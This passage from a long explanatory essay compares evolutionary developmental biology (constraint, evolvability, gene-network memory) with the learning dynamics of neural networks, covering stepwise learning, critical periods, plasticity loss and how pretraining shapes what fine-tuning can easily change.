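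This result is compatible with Riedl's idea, because a feature's burden depends on how much else relies on it, not on how early it appears. Mouse and zebrafish embryos divide and fold quite differently at first but reach a similar middle stage. Later development seems to need that stage, however the embryo reaches it.

Zeng and Irie discuss several experiments on why the middle stage changes so little. In zebrafish, clawed frogs and chickens, disturbing embryos before that stage killed more of them than disturbing them during it, which counts against the explanation that mutations affecting the middle stage are more deadly. Roundworm lines that had accumulated mutations under very weak selection still differed least in the middle of development. Even among medaka fish siblings with almost identical genes, gene activity varied least around that stage.

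These results suggest that development produces little variation at the middle stage even before selection acts. But Zeng and Irie point out that past selection for a reliable middle stage may have caused this stability, and nobody can test the extinct animals in which the stage first became fixed. They also doubt that stability alone could keep a body plan unchanged indefinitely, since development itself can evolve. The evidence that this bias exists today is therefore better than the evidence that it has preserved body plans for half a billion years.

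### Why networks often learn in steps

Training can also build structure in a regular order. The simplest example is a *two-layer linear network*, whose units only add up weighted inputs. It can compute only what a single layer of weights can, but it learns differently, as Saxe and colleagues showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

Suppose that a pattern in the inputs predicts a pattern in the outputs with strength s. The network passes the signal through a weight a in the first layer and a weight b in the second, which multiplies it by ab. If the loss is ½(s − ab)² and the steps are very small, the weights change at the rates

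da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t is training time. If both weights are close to zero, they barely move, even though the loss is high. The point where both equal zero is a *saddle point*, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions.

If a and b start out equal, their product p = ab follows

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

While p is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s. Suppose two separate patterns have strengths of 5 and 1, and p starts at 0.001 for each. By time 1.3, the network has learned 99% of the stronger pattern but only 1.4% of the weaker one. It has learned half of the weaker pattern by about time 3.5. For much of the time between these two points, the loss hardly falls.

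With a single layer, the rate would be da/dt = s − a, and the network would have learned the same fraction of both patterns at any given time. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) also contrasts the sudden transitions of deep networks with the smooth progress of shallow ones.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extend this explanation. Two units with identical weights have identical slopes, so they stay identical and act as one. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a while, and training slows near the best solution the narrow network could reach. Training speeds up again as another unit starts to act separately. In an image network, the extra unit may be a filter that scans the picture. In a transformer, it may be an *attention head*, a component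 that selects which other parts of a text to use.

The detailed analysis covers only certain two-layer networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that a similar bias towards simple weights affects how deeper networks leave their first plateau. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), it was still an open problem whether such steps continue throughout the training of deep networks. Larger starting weights can remove the steps.

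The order also depends on the training method. Muon, a method used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, rescales each step so that all the patterns in a layer's update have about the same size. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) explain that a simplified version learns all the patterns at once and at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker ones first.

### Watching structure form

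Researchers look for stages in more realistic networks by saving copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues did this with a small transformer that predicted the next piece of a text. It first learned which pieces often follow one another, then common longer phrases. Some attention heads then began to track which piece came before each one. Other heads later used this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current piece and predict whatever had followed it.

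The later heads depend on the earlier ones, much as the spinal cord depends on signals from the notochord. But one structure often appears before another without being necessary for it. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistics first, but adds that they may just be learning the most frequent patterns first. Showing that a later ability depends on an earlier structure requires an experiment that removes the structure.

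Angelica Chen and colleagues did such an experiment in 2023 on a masked language model, which learns by filling in missing words. During a brief period of training, some attention heads start to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss drops steeply, and the network then becomes better at grammar. They added a penalty to the loss that discouraged these links. Networks trained with the penalty throughout did worse on tests of grammar, which is good evidence that this ability depends on the links. But a brief penalty early in training, later removed, made the final network better than one trained without the penalty, because the links also compete with other useful structures.

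### When the order changes the result

Learning things in a fixed order does not necessarily limit the final network. In the example with strengths of 5 and 1, the network eventually learns both patterns, and it would compute the same function if it had learned them in the reverse order.

The outcome is different if two features can do the same job. Suppose that the correct answer is y, and that one input always equals 2y and another always equals y. Each input has its own path through the two layers, with products p₁ and p₂ that again start at 0.001. The network's output is

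(2p₁ + p₂)y

and training stops when 2p₁ + p₂ = 1. The larger input's path grows at twice the rate. Once it has removed the error, nothing is left to drive the other path. It ends up supplying 98% of the output, compared with 80% in a single-layer network that starts from zero. If the larger input later disappeared, the two-layer network would give only 2% of the right answer, although the remaining input is enough to get it exactly right.

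Harshay Shah and colleagues found in 2020 that an easy feature can keep ordinary networks from using a harder one. In some of their data, a single threshold on one feature separated two classes. A second feature also identified the class, but its values fell into three bands that alternated between the classes. The networks relied on the first feature. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), they did this even when the first feature left a smaller margin between the classes.

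The feature that is easier to learn is sometimes the better one to rely on. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position also identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than those trained with Muon, and their best accuracy without the pixel was higher. When the pixel was bright, the networks trained with Muon did better.

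They also trained a network to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 possible combinations. SGD and the simplified version of Muon both learned these 14 perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD could translate the other 35. It had learned a simple rule that all the formats shared, while the network trained with simplified Muon had memorised the pairs. Learning in steps may have helped SGD find the rule, but the two methods differ in every update, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of learning in steps from the methods' other biases.

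### Blurred images early in training

Research on *critical periods* uses the other mapping, in which training corresponds to development. If a kitten has one eye covered early in life, its sight in that eye may never fully recover. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, ran a similar experiment on networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes. They blurred the images at the start of training, then trained on clear images for another 160 *epochs*, or passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without the blur.

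Blurring the training images for 40 epochs did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began late in training. Turning the images upside down early on caused no lasting damage. Replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the images. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images learns that fine detail does not exist. The network comes to rely mostly on its last layer, and this hardly changes when it is then trained on clear images.

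The damage is less permanent than these results suggest. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the damage using a step size that shrank by 3% per epoch, as is common in training. When the clear images arrived after 140 blurred epochs, the steps were about 1.4% of their original size. Resetting the step size to its starting value removed most of the damage. Starting on just 1,000 images had done even more harm than blurring, and the reset removed all of it.

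Small steps cannot fully explain the critical period, because Achille and colleagues also found one with a constant step size. But Pawlak's result shows that a different procedure could usually still reach a good solution. Recovery was harder when only some classes had been blurred, since the network kept confusing those classes with others even when its overall accuracy was high.

### Losing the ability to learn

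A network may also become worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long series of tasks, including thousands based on a large collection of photographs. Deep networks trained with standard methods gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they learned no better than a shallow network. This *loss of plasticity* differs from forgetting, which affects what a network already knows. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes a remedy in which selected units are repeatedly given new random weights during training.

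Larger networks lose plasticity later in training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They trained each network on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words) of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the network on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned.

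Practice with other languages helped at first, but every network eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The number of language blocks before this decline was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a network therefore delayed the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a network with a billion weights and 9 trillion for one with seven billion, but these are well beyond the sizes tested. The decline also starts from the network's best performance, so it may still learn Vietnamese faster than it did after the first cycle.

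Three smaller networks also declined when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. Many units became almost inactive in some networks, but the second-smallest network lost plasticity badly even though its number of such units did not keep rising.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in a publicly released model with a billion weights. After further training to follow instructions, a version first trained on 3 trillion tokens did 2 to 3% worse on several tests than one first trained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers found no such effect in a seven-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

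Springer and colleagues found that, in smaller networks, changes of the same size did more damage the longer the network had trained. This is closer to Riedl's burden than to a simple inability to learn, because new training disrupts what the network already does. Smaller steps reduce the damage but also limit how much the network can adapt.

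## Can evolution make useful variation easier to produce?

Features that many other features depend on are hard to change, but they can also make other changes easier. Starfish and their relatives have bodies with five-part symmetry, which severely limits their shape, yet the group has evolved a great variety of forms. Brigandt quotes this example from a report of the 1981 Berlin conference.

### From constraint to evolvability

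Biologists now usually discuss such opportunities as *evolvability*, a lineage's capacity for useful heritable variation. (Valiant's mathematical use of the word is different.) Research on evolvability grew rapidly in the late 1990s, but Nuño de la Rosa and Müller trace the developmental version of the idea to a short 1991 paper by Alberch. He treated evolvability as a property of developmental systems and thought it required a balance between stability and variability. He also suggested that evolvability could itself evolve, through a new level of selection acting on the properties of development.

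In 1996 Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg proposed that *modularity* promotes evolvability. Development is modular if the genes that affect one group of traits have little effect on other traits. In the earlier example of arms and legs, with a covariance of 0.9, selection for longer arms and shorter legs changed each by only 0.1. If the covariance were zero, the same selection would change each by 1. But selection for longer arms and longer legs would then change each by 1 instead of 1.9, so modularity helps only if selection tends to act on the two traits separately.

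In 1998, Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart added a list of properties of cells and embryos, which they later developed into a theory. Brigandt regards the change from "constraint" to "evolvability" as largely rhetorical. The newer word was easier for other evolutionary biologists to accept because it does not suggest a rival to selection.

Brigandt also warns that evolvability explains little by itself. Calling salt soluble only describes what it does, while the structure of its crystals explains why it dissolves. Similarly, an explanation of why a lineage varies usefully has to come from how its embryos develop.

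### How development absorbs a change

*The Theory of Facilitated Variation* (Gerhart and Kirschner, 2007) offers an explanation of this kind. It starts from *conserved core processes*, such as copying DNA, moving materials around a cell and sending signals between cells. Many of these processes are more than a billion years old. About 79% of mouse genes have counterparts outside the chordates, the group made up of vertebrates and their closest relatives.

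Most mutations that alter the working parts of these processes are lethal. Gerhart and Kirschner argue that for the past half billion years, animals have therefore evolved mainly by changing when, where and how strongly they use the processes. They think two features of the processes make such changes easy.

One is *weak regulatory linkage*, in which a simple signal releases a complicated response that the cells can already make. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold described a small group of cells in the vertebrate embryo that causes nearby cells to form the nervous system. The group releases a few substances that block the signal by which the nearby cells inhibit their own development into nervous tissue. Biologists had assumed that it sent detailed instructions. Because the signal contains so little information, evolution can move it, strengthen it or replace it without redesigning the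 response. For example, temperature determines sex in some reptiles and chromosomes do so in others, but the underlying mechanism is similar in all vertebrates.

The other feature is *exploratory behaviour*, in which a process produces many outcomes and keeps the useful ones. For example, far more nerve fibres grow out from the spinal cord than the body needs. Those that happen to reach a muscle receive a protein that preserves them, and the rest shrink back.

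Blood vessels also reach their targets without a detailed plan, because cells short of oxygen release signals that make nearby vessels grow towards them. Gerhart and Kirschner point out that the same process supplies a growing limb, meets the demands of pregnancy and feeds tumours.

Blood vessels grow to wherever tissue needs oxygen, which removes a constraint on the evolution of a wing. If genes fixed the course of every vessel, a mutation that lengthened the finger bones of a bat's ancestor would cause the end of the finger to die for lack of blood, unless a second mutation lengthened the vessels too. If each mutation occurred in one birth in 100,000 (an invented figure), both would occur together in about one in 10 billion. Selection would usually remove either mutation before the other arose. Because the vessels grow to supply the longer finger, the first mutation is enough. Muscles and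 nerves adjust to the longer bones as well.

Kaznatcheev and Kording call a process that accommodates changes elsewhere in this way a *developmental deconstraint*. The constraint it removes is selective in Richardson and Chipman's scheme, because the embryo could have formed a long finger but the finger would not have survived. The process makes the mutation survivable, but a longer finger may still be no use to the animal.

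Finch beaks provide some experimental evidence. Clifford Tabin's group compared embryos of two Galápagos finch species and found that the species with the heavier beak produced the signalling protein Bmp earlier and in larger amounts. When they added Bmp to a chick's developing beak, the beak grew deep and broad, but its parts still fitted together and joined the head properly. Darwin's finches may therefore not have needed a separate mutation for each part of the beak.

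Gerhart and Kirschner ask whether their theory is testable or only a rationalisation after the fact. They predict that biologists will keep finding old processes in new combinations, and that when experimenters make small regulatory changes, the resulting animals will be viable because other parts adjust. The second prediction is the better test, because the first could come true even if the old processes did nothing to make variation more useful.

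### A gene network that learns

The theory describes what helps animals vary, but not how selection could have produced an arrangement that helps future generations. *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"* (Watson, Wagner and colleagues, 2014) proposes an answer based on a simulated gene regulatory network, a set of genes that switch one another on and off. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) uses the same kind of model and describes its steps in detail.

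The genotype has two parts. A list G contains a direct effect on each trait, which sets the trait's starting level. A table B contains the interactions between traits, and its entry b_ij determines how strongly the level of trait j raises or lowers trait i.

Development begins with the levels in G and updates them repeatedly. *Plasticity-led evolution as an intrinsic property of developmental gene regulatory networks* (2023) gives the rule for a simpler network devised by Andreas Wagner:

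new pᵢ = σ(Σⱼ b_ij pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the level of trait i, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps levels within fixed limits. The updates continue until the pattern is stable. Jaeger, Laubichler and Callebaut (2015), in *The Comet Cometh*, give the example of two genes that repress each other. One gene ends up on and the other off, and their starting levels determine which one stays on.

Selection then compares the adult pattern P with a target S, a list that contains +1 for each trait the environment favours at a high level and −1 for each it favours at a low one. With N traits, the fitness is

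½(1 + P·S/N)

where P·S multiplies each trait by its target and adds up the results. Fitness is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the exact opposite. If a mutation raises fitness, the population adopts it. Otherwise the mutation disappears.

The target changes from time to time. In Kouvaris and colleagues' version, mutations alter the direct effects thousands of times more than they alter the interactions. The traits can therefore adapt quickly to each new target, while the interactions change slowly and accumulate the effects of many targets.

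### Four traits and two targets

Suppose the environment alternates between two targets for four traits, ++++ and ++−−. Traits 1 and 2 have the same sign in both targets, and so do traits 3 and 4. Traits 1 and 3 have the same sign only in the first.

While the target is ++−−, the direct effects might bring the levels to (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). A mutation that raises b₁₂ by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the push on trait 1. This moves trait 1 towards its target, so selection keeps the mutation. Raising b₁₃ by the same amount adds 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05, which moves trait 1 away from its target, so selection removes the mutation and favours a lower b₁₃. When the target is ++++, trait 3 is positive and selection favours a higher b₁₃. Over many alternations, b₁₂ keeps growing, while the changes in b₁₃ roughly cancel.

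In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a similar rule for the brain, in which the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. Neurons would follow Hebb's rule directly, whereas here random mutation and selection have the same effect. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015) cites a related result by Mihaela Pavlicev and colleagues, who analysed a gene that controls the correlation between two traits. A positive correlation evolves if selection favours both traits together, and a negative one evolves if selection favours one trait and opposes the other.

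Suppose the links within each pair and each trait's effect on itself eventually reach a strength of 2, and the links between pairs are zero. If development starts from the random levels (0.6, −0.2, −0.5, 0.1), traits 1 and 2 each receive a push of 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, and traits 3 and 4 each receive −0.8. If σ is the hyperbolic tangent, a common S-shaped function, the first update gives (0.66, 0.66, −0.66, −0.66) and the second brings every level to about 0.99 or −0.99. Development has reproduced the past target ++−− from a start that did not match it, without needing selection for that target. Watson and colleagues call this developmental memory.

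Without the links, development could produce all 16 patterns of high and low traits. With them, it produces only four: the two past targets and their mirror images, which such a network always stores as well. A mutation that lowers the first starting level from 0.6 to 0.1 now makes traits 1 and 2 both negative, which would take two mutations without the links. But if the environment began to favour +−+−, one of the twelve lost patterns, the population could not produce it until the links themselves had changed. Whether the links are a developmental constraint or a source of evolvability therefore depends on the environment.

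### New combinations of old parts

Recalling old solutions helps only if old conditions return. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) simulated the evolution of small electronic circuits and RNA molecules to test whether a population could also become better at meeting demands it had never faced.

The circuits had four inputs and up to twelve logic gates. One goal was to switch on if exactly one of the first two inputs was on, or exactly one of the last two. Some populations of 5,000 circuits evolved towards this goal for 100,000 generations. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations. One part might become "both inputs are the same", for instance, but the goal always divided the inputs into the same two pairs.

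Populations that evolved under changing goals developed circuits with a separate module for each part of the task. These populations could often adapt to a familiar goal within one generation, usually with one or two mutations. Populations that evolved under a fixed goal needed about five times as many mutations. In the circuits that evolved under changing goals, a mutation in one module also had about a quarter as much effect on the other modules.

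Parter and colleagues then mixed equal numbers from the two kinds of population and gave them a new goal. When the goal combined familiar parts in a new way, descendants of the population with changing goals took over in about 75% of the circuit runs and 68% of the RNA runs. When one of the parts was new, they took over in about 70% of the circuit runs, but there was no significant difference in the RNA runs. With randomly chosen goals, descendants of each population took over equally often.

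The advantage was therefore modest and depended on how closely the new goal resembled the old ones. When the goal stayed constant and selection slightly favoured smaller circuits, the capacity for useful variation fell sharply within a few tens of generations. Modular circuits usually contain more gates than the best circuit for any single goal.

Populations with changing goals had less genetic variation, because storing information about past goals left fewer parts of the genotype free to vary. This conflicts with Gerhart and Kirschner's theory, which predicts that facilitated variation increases the genetic variation in a population. Parter and colleagues suggest that more complex models might behave differently.

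### Over-fitting to the past

A network can also fit its past targets too closely. Kouvaris and colleagues simulated insect-like creatures with four features, such as wings and antennae. Each feature was controlled by four traits and had two useful states. They chose a family of eight creatures built from these features and used only three of them as targets.

The outcome depended on how fast the target changed. When it changed every two generations, the network learned to produce a single compromise that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, the network produced only the first target. At intermediate rates it produced all three, along with three members of the family that selection had never favoured. But these three were rare, and the network did not produce the whole family at any rate of change.

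As the simulation continued, the network got better at producing past targets but eventually got worse at producing the rest of the family. Engineers call this *over-fitting*, which happens when a model learns accidental details of its examples at the expense of the general pattern.

In the four-trait example, suppose the population has also spent equal time with a third target, −−++. Each link within a pair has grown in all three environments, for a total of 3 units. Each link between pairs has grown in one environment and shrunk in two, for a total of −1. These links are negative only because the population has not encountered −−−−, and they make development less likely to produce that pattern.

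Kouvaris and colleagues tried to prevent over-fitting by subtracting a penalty for link strength from fitness. A penalty that rises with the square of a link's strength weakens strong links more than weak ones. If it reduced every link by a third, the example's links of 3 and −1 would become 2 and about −0.67, so the accidental link would survive. A penalty that rises in proportion to a link's strength weakens all links by the same amount. Weakening each by 1 would leave 2 and 0, which removes the accidental link.

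The simulation results supported this reasoning. The squared cost stopped the over-fitting from getting worse, while the simple cost led the network to produce all eight creatures, including one it could not otherwise make. Random noise in the targets helped a little but only delayed over-fitting. With the simple cost, populations also adapted faster to new targets from the family.

A penalty on links is biologically plausible, since cells use energy to make the proteins that regulate genes. But the test favored this penalty, because the creatures' features were independent and the network never needed links between them. If wings were useful only with a particular tail, a network would need a link between the two, and too high a penalty would remove it. In the simulations, a very high penalty prevented the network from learning anything.

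### Does this require foresight?

Selection cannot favour a trait for its future benefits, which is a serious objection to any claim that evolution prepares organisms for new environments. The objection does not apply to the network models, because each link spreads by raising fitness in the current environment. The link helps later only if later environments resemble earlier ones, just as a trained network does well on new photographs only if they resemble the old ones. When Parter and colleagues chose goals at random, this resemblance was missing, and past evolution did not help with new goals.

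Alberch's new level of selection is also unnecessary here. Kouvaris and colleagues represent the whole population by one average genotype, so selection cannot favor one lineage over another for its capacity to vary.

Selection on *phenotypic plasticity*, the ability of one genotype to produce different phenotypes in different conditions, offers another route. *Development and selective grain make plasticity 'take the lead' in adaptive evolution* (2021) explains that an animal may meet many conditions in its life but has only one genotype. Within a generation, selection can therefore act on a whole range of responses to the environment, but not on the range of forms that mutations might produce. If both ranges depend on the same developmental process, improving the responses will also change the effects of mutations, as it did in the paper's simulations.

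Conrad Waddington showed experimentally that evolution can build on such responses. He exposed fruit flies to ether, heat or salt, which caused some to develop unusual forms, and bred from those flies. After 21 generations of treatment and selection, some flies developed the new form without the treatment. This worked only in populations with plenty of genetic variation, which suggests that selection had combined many small genetic differences already present. The experiment doesn't show that later mutations became more useful.

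Another objection is that variability is a by-product. Blood vessels that grow towards tissue short of oxygen help every animal to heal and grow, which is enough to explain why selection keeps them. Kaznatcheev and Kording distinguish this benefit to the individual from the benefit to its lineage, whose members can survive more mutations. The by-product explanation is probably right for blood vessels. It weakens the claim that selection favoured evolvability for its own sake, but the vessels still make a longer finger survivable, regardless of why they evolved.

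*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) proposes that learning of this kind may not need selection. If the connections in a network yield slightly under stress, and the network is occasionally disturbed, its structure can change in a way equivalent to associative learning. The paper argues that gene networks and ecosystems meet these conditions, so the process could occur in them, but it does not show how much the process has contributed to evolution.

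### Evidence beyond the models

Most of the evidence that evolution improves variation comes from simulations, and their results on the benefit are mixed. In *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* (2023), the effects of mutations on two traits became correlated when the best values of the traits changed together, but not when they changed independently. Draghi and Whitlock (2012) also found that these correlations came to match environmental changes in simulated populations that had evolved plasticity. But these populations generally did not respond much faster to selection than populations from a constant environment. A match between variation and past selection is therefore not enough to show that evolvability has increased.

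In living animals, selection can change how traits vary together. A review by Svensson and colleagues (2021) reports that predators have strengthened correlations between traits in sticklebacks, while domestication has sometimes weakened the links between animals' personality traits. However, selection can create a correlation simply by removing individuals with the wrong combination of traits, whereas the learning models require a change in the combinations that new mutations produce.

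*Detecting natural selection in trait-trait coevolution* (2023) separates the effects of selection from those of mutation by comparing the effects of mutations with differences between evolved lineages of yeast and flies. Many pairs of traits were correlated differently in the two sets of data. Natural yeast strains were also more modular than mutants, with stronger correlations within groups of traits, weaker ones between groups, or both. Selection evidently favoured modularity in yeast, but mutations have not come to produce it to the same degree. This counts against a simple version of the learning theory, in which the effects of mutation come to match whatever selection has favoured.

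The match between mutation and long-term divergence in fly wings is more encouraging for the theory, though it has other possible explanations. Over millions of years, gene networks can change a lot while the body they build stays the same. According to *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017), biologists do not know whether these changes affect how fast or in which direction bodies later evolve.

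## Does pretraining decide what a network can easily become?

In the simulated gene networks that evolved under changing targets, one mutation could switch several related traits together. Some researchers think large neural networks acquire a similar property. A *pretrained model* is a network that has already trained on broad data, such as text from the internet. People usually adapt it to a particular task by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. If these researchers are right, small changes to a pretrained model's weights should often change its behaviour in coherent ways, while similar changes to an untrained network should not.

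Successful fine-tuning is weak evidence that pretraining decides what a network can easily become, because gradient descent, unlike mutation, changes the weights in directions that lower the loss. Changing the weights at random is a closer test.

### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to all the weights of language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They then measured how often the altered model did better on a task. If θ is the list of pretrained weights, ε the random change and s the score, the chance of improving by at least m is

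δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

The chance that a random change would improve a pretrained model rose steadily with the model's size. The changes that most improved one task, such as arithmetic, tended to make the model worse at others, such as chemistry. In a related test, random changes did not improve a very small pretrained model or untrained networks of any size.

Gan and Isola looked for the cause in a small network that predicted how a curve would continue. Without pretraining, random changes to the weights hardly affected its predictions. After pretraining on waves, straight lines and several other kinds of curve, random changes made it predict a variety of such curves, some of which fitted a new straight line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted the line almost perfectly, and random changes added little variety. We would expect this from the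 gene-network models, where the variety of past targets also shaped what mutations could produce.

The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Gan and Isola made up to 5,000 random variants of a model, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training. But in one model's results on school mathematics, 19.0% of the test questions were newly marked correct only because the answer was now in the required format. On another 12.3%, the original model's answer had been wrong and the new one was right.

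Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, obtained similar gains without changing any weights. To make each variant, they added a fixed random number to the score the language model gives each possible next token, so that the variant favoured some tokens over others. They then selected variants and combined their votes as before. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised a seven-billion-weight model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random changes to the weights raised it to 74.7%. When both methods used the same number of variants, their results were statistically indistinguishable for 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

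The gains from voting are therefore poor evidence that a pretrained model is surrounded by expert networks. Voting can't explain the rising chance of improvement, since Gan and Isola measured that chance on one variant at a time. But a random preference for certain words might produce many of those improvements too. The curve experiment supports the analogy with evolution more clearly, though it used a very simple network.

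### How few changes are enough?

Another line of evidence concerns how much of a pretrained model has to change. In 2020 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues measured the *intrinsic dimension* of fine-tuning. The method restricts the weights to

w = w₀ + Pv

where w₀ is the list of pretrained weights, P is a fixed table of random numbers and v is a short list of numbers that training can adjust. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of v that works nearly as well as adjusting every weight. As Gan and Isola report, fine-tuning often succeeded with a surprisingly short list.

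If the good solutions for a network with three weights form a flat plane, a line through the starting point in a random direction will almost certainly cross it, but if there is only one good solution, the line will almost certainly miss it. Success with a few random directions therefore suggests that good solutions are plentiful. It doesn't suggest that the model can change in only a few directions, so a low intrinsic dimension is not the counterpart of a line of least resistance.

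In *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a widely used method by Edward Hu and colleagues, training determines the directions. LoRA leaves each table of weights W unchanged and adds to it the product BA of two much smaller tables, B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Gan and Isola also cite a 2026 study by Morris and colleagues in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks by changing only 13 numbers.

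Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested an even simpler change. They added one list of numbers to the output of each layer and used the same lists for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 language models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the lists contained about 40,000 numbers, while LoRA used 9.2 million.

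Because the added lists never vary, any difference between the answers to two questions must come from how the original model processes them. Gröger and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already given the model the necessary abilities and that adaptation only puts them to use. This seems right for a behaviour such as answering in French, but the lists can evidently store new information too, so their success at a task doesn't prove that the model could already do it. When Gröger and colleagues taught the models two arbitrary rules, one of which was a letter cipher, the constant lists again did as well as LoRA, even though pretraining could not have supplied those rules.

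The same researchers also split the changes made by trained LoRA adapters into a constant part and a part that varies with the input. When they replaced each adapter's changes with their average over all inputs, the models kept 85% of the improvement on the 17 tasks and 74% on the arbitrary rules. When they removed the average instead, the models kept 61% of the improvement on the tasks. A constant change is therefore often enough to get most of the improvement, but it isn't the only way.

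Checkpoints of a seven-billion-weight model give better evidence that pretraining matters. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the constant lists raised the model's accuracy at classifying texts from 57% to 86%. But on science questions and several other kinds of task, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining had reached 105 billion tokens. At 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while the constant lists managed only seven or eight. By 105 billion tokens, the constant lists did about as well as LoRA, so pretraining had allowed a much simpler method to make a change that at first needed a flexible one.

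### Starting weights that evolved

Pretraining usually improves a model's performance and makes it easier to adapt, so the second effect is hard to study alone. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, separated the two effects in small networks. In each generation, they trained every network briefly by gradient descent and selected those that performed best afterwards. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before training, with random mutations. Selection could therefore favour networks that learned well, but the offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned.

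In one model of the *Baldwin effect*, in which an ability to learn influences the course of genetic evolution, neural networks evolved over 4,000 generations. One task was to learn which attributes belong to which items, such as birds and fish. The networks' performance before training did not improve over the generations and sometimes became worse, but the evolved networks learned the task in 148 passes through the data, compared with an average of 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. On a second task, balancing a pole, the evolved network was no better before training than an untrained one.

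Selection can thus improve how a network responds to training without improving the network itself. The experiment doesn't show that the evolved networks would learn *other* tasks faster, because they evolved and were trained on the same one. They may also have learned faster simply because they started with larger weights. Random mutations tend to enlarge weights as they accumulate, and larger starting weights can remove the plateaus that slow the early training of layered networks. Networks usually learn broad categories before narrow ones, but those from late in evolution did not, which fits this explanation. Comparing them with networks that have random weights of the same size would help show whether evolution had found anything more specific than larger weights.

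### Two networks that draw the same skull

A model can also perform perfectly and still respond badly to small changes. Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that ordinary training tends to produce such models. They studied networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's position and outputting its colour. Running a network on every pixel produces the whole picture, which therefore shows everything the network does.

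Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The software mutated the networks that generated them, sometimes adding units or connections. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave random weights to a network with the same layout as the skull network and trained it with SGD to copy the picture, and the copy looked identical.

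They then varied one weight at a time in each network. In the bred network, varying one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and varying another made an eye wink. In the trained network, such changes smeared the picture and broke its symmetry. Symmetrical patterns appeared in the bred network's early layers, and its later layers built on them. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, as if the network had learned the two halves of the skull separately.

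Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because several mechanisms do a job that one could do, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. The bred network has a *unified factored representation*, in which one mechanism produces each regularity and features can change independently. This representation resembles the modular circuits that evolved under changing goals, and it makes a similar kind of variation easy.

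One possible explanation is that the bred network's ancestors drew symmetrical patterns long before any of them drew a face, so the skull inherited its symmetry. SGD instead trained its network directly on the finished picture. The fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with existing pictures as fixed targets, and the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. This fits the proof that small blind mutations follow the same slope as gradient descent on average. Mutation has no obvious advantage when networks are selected only for how well their output matches a target.

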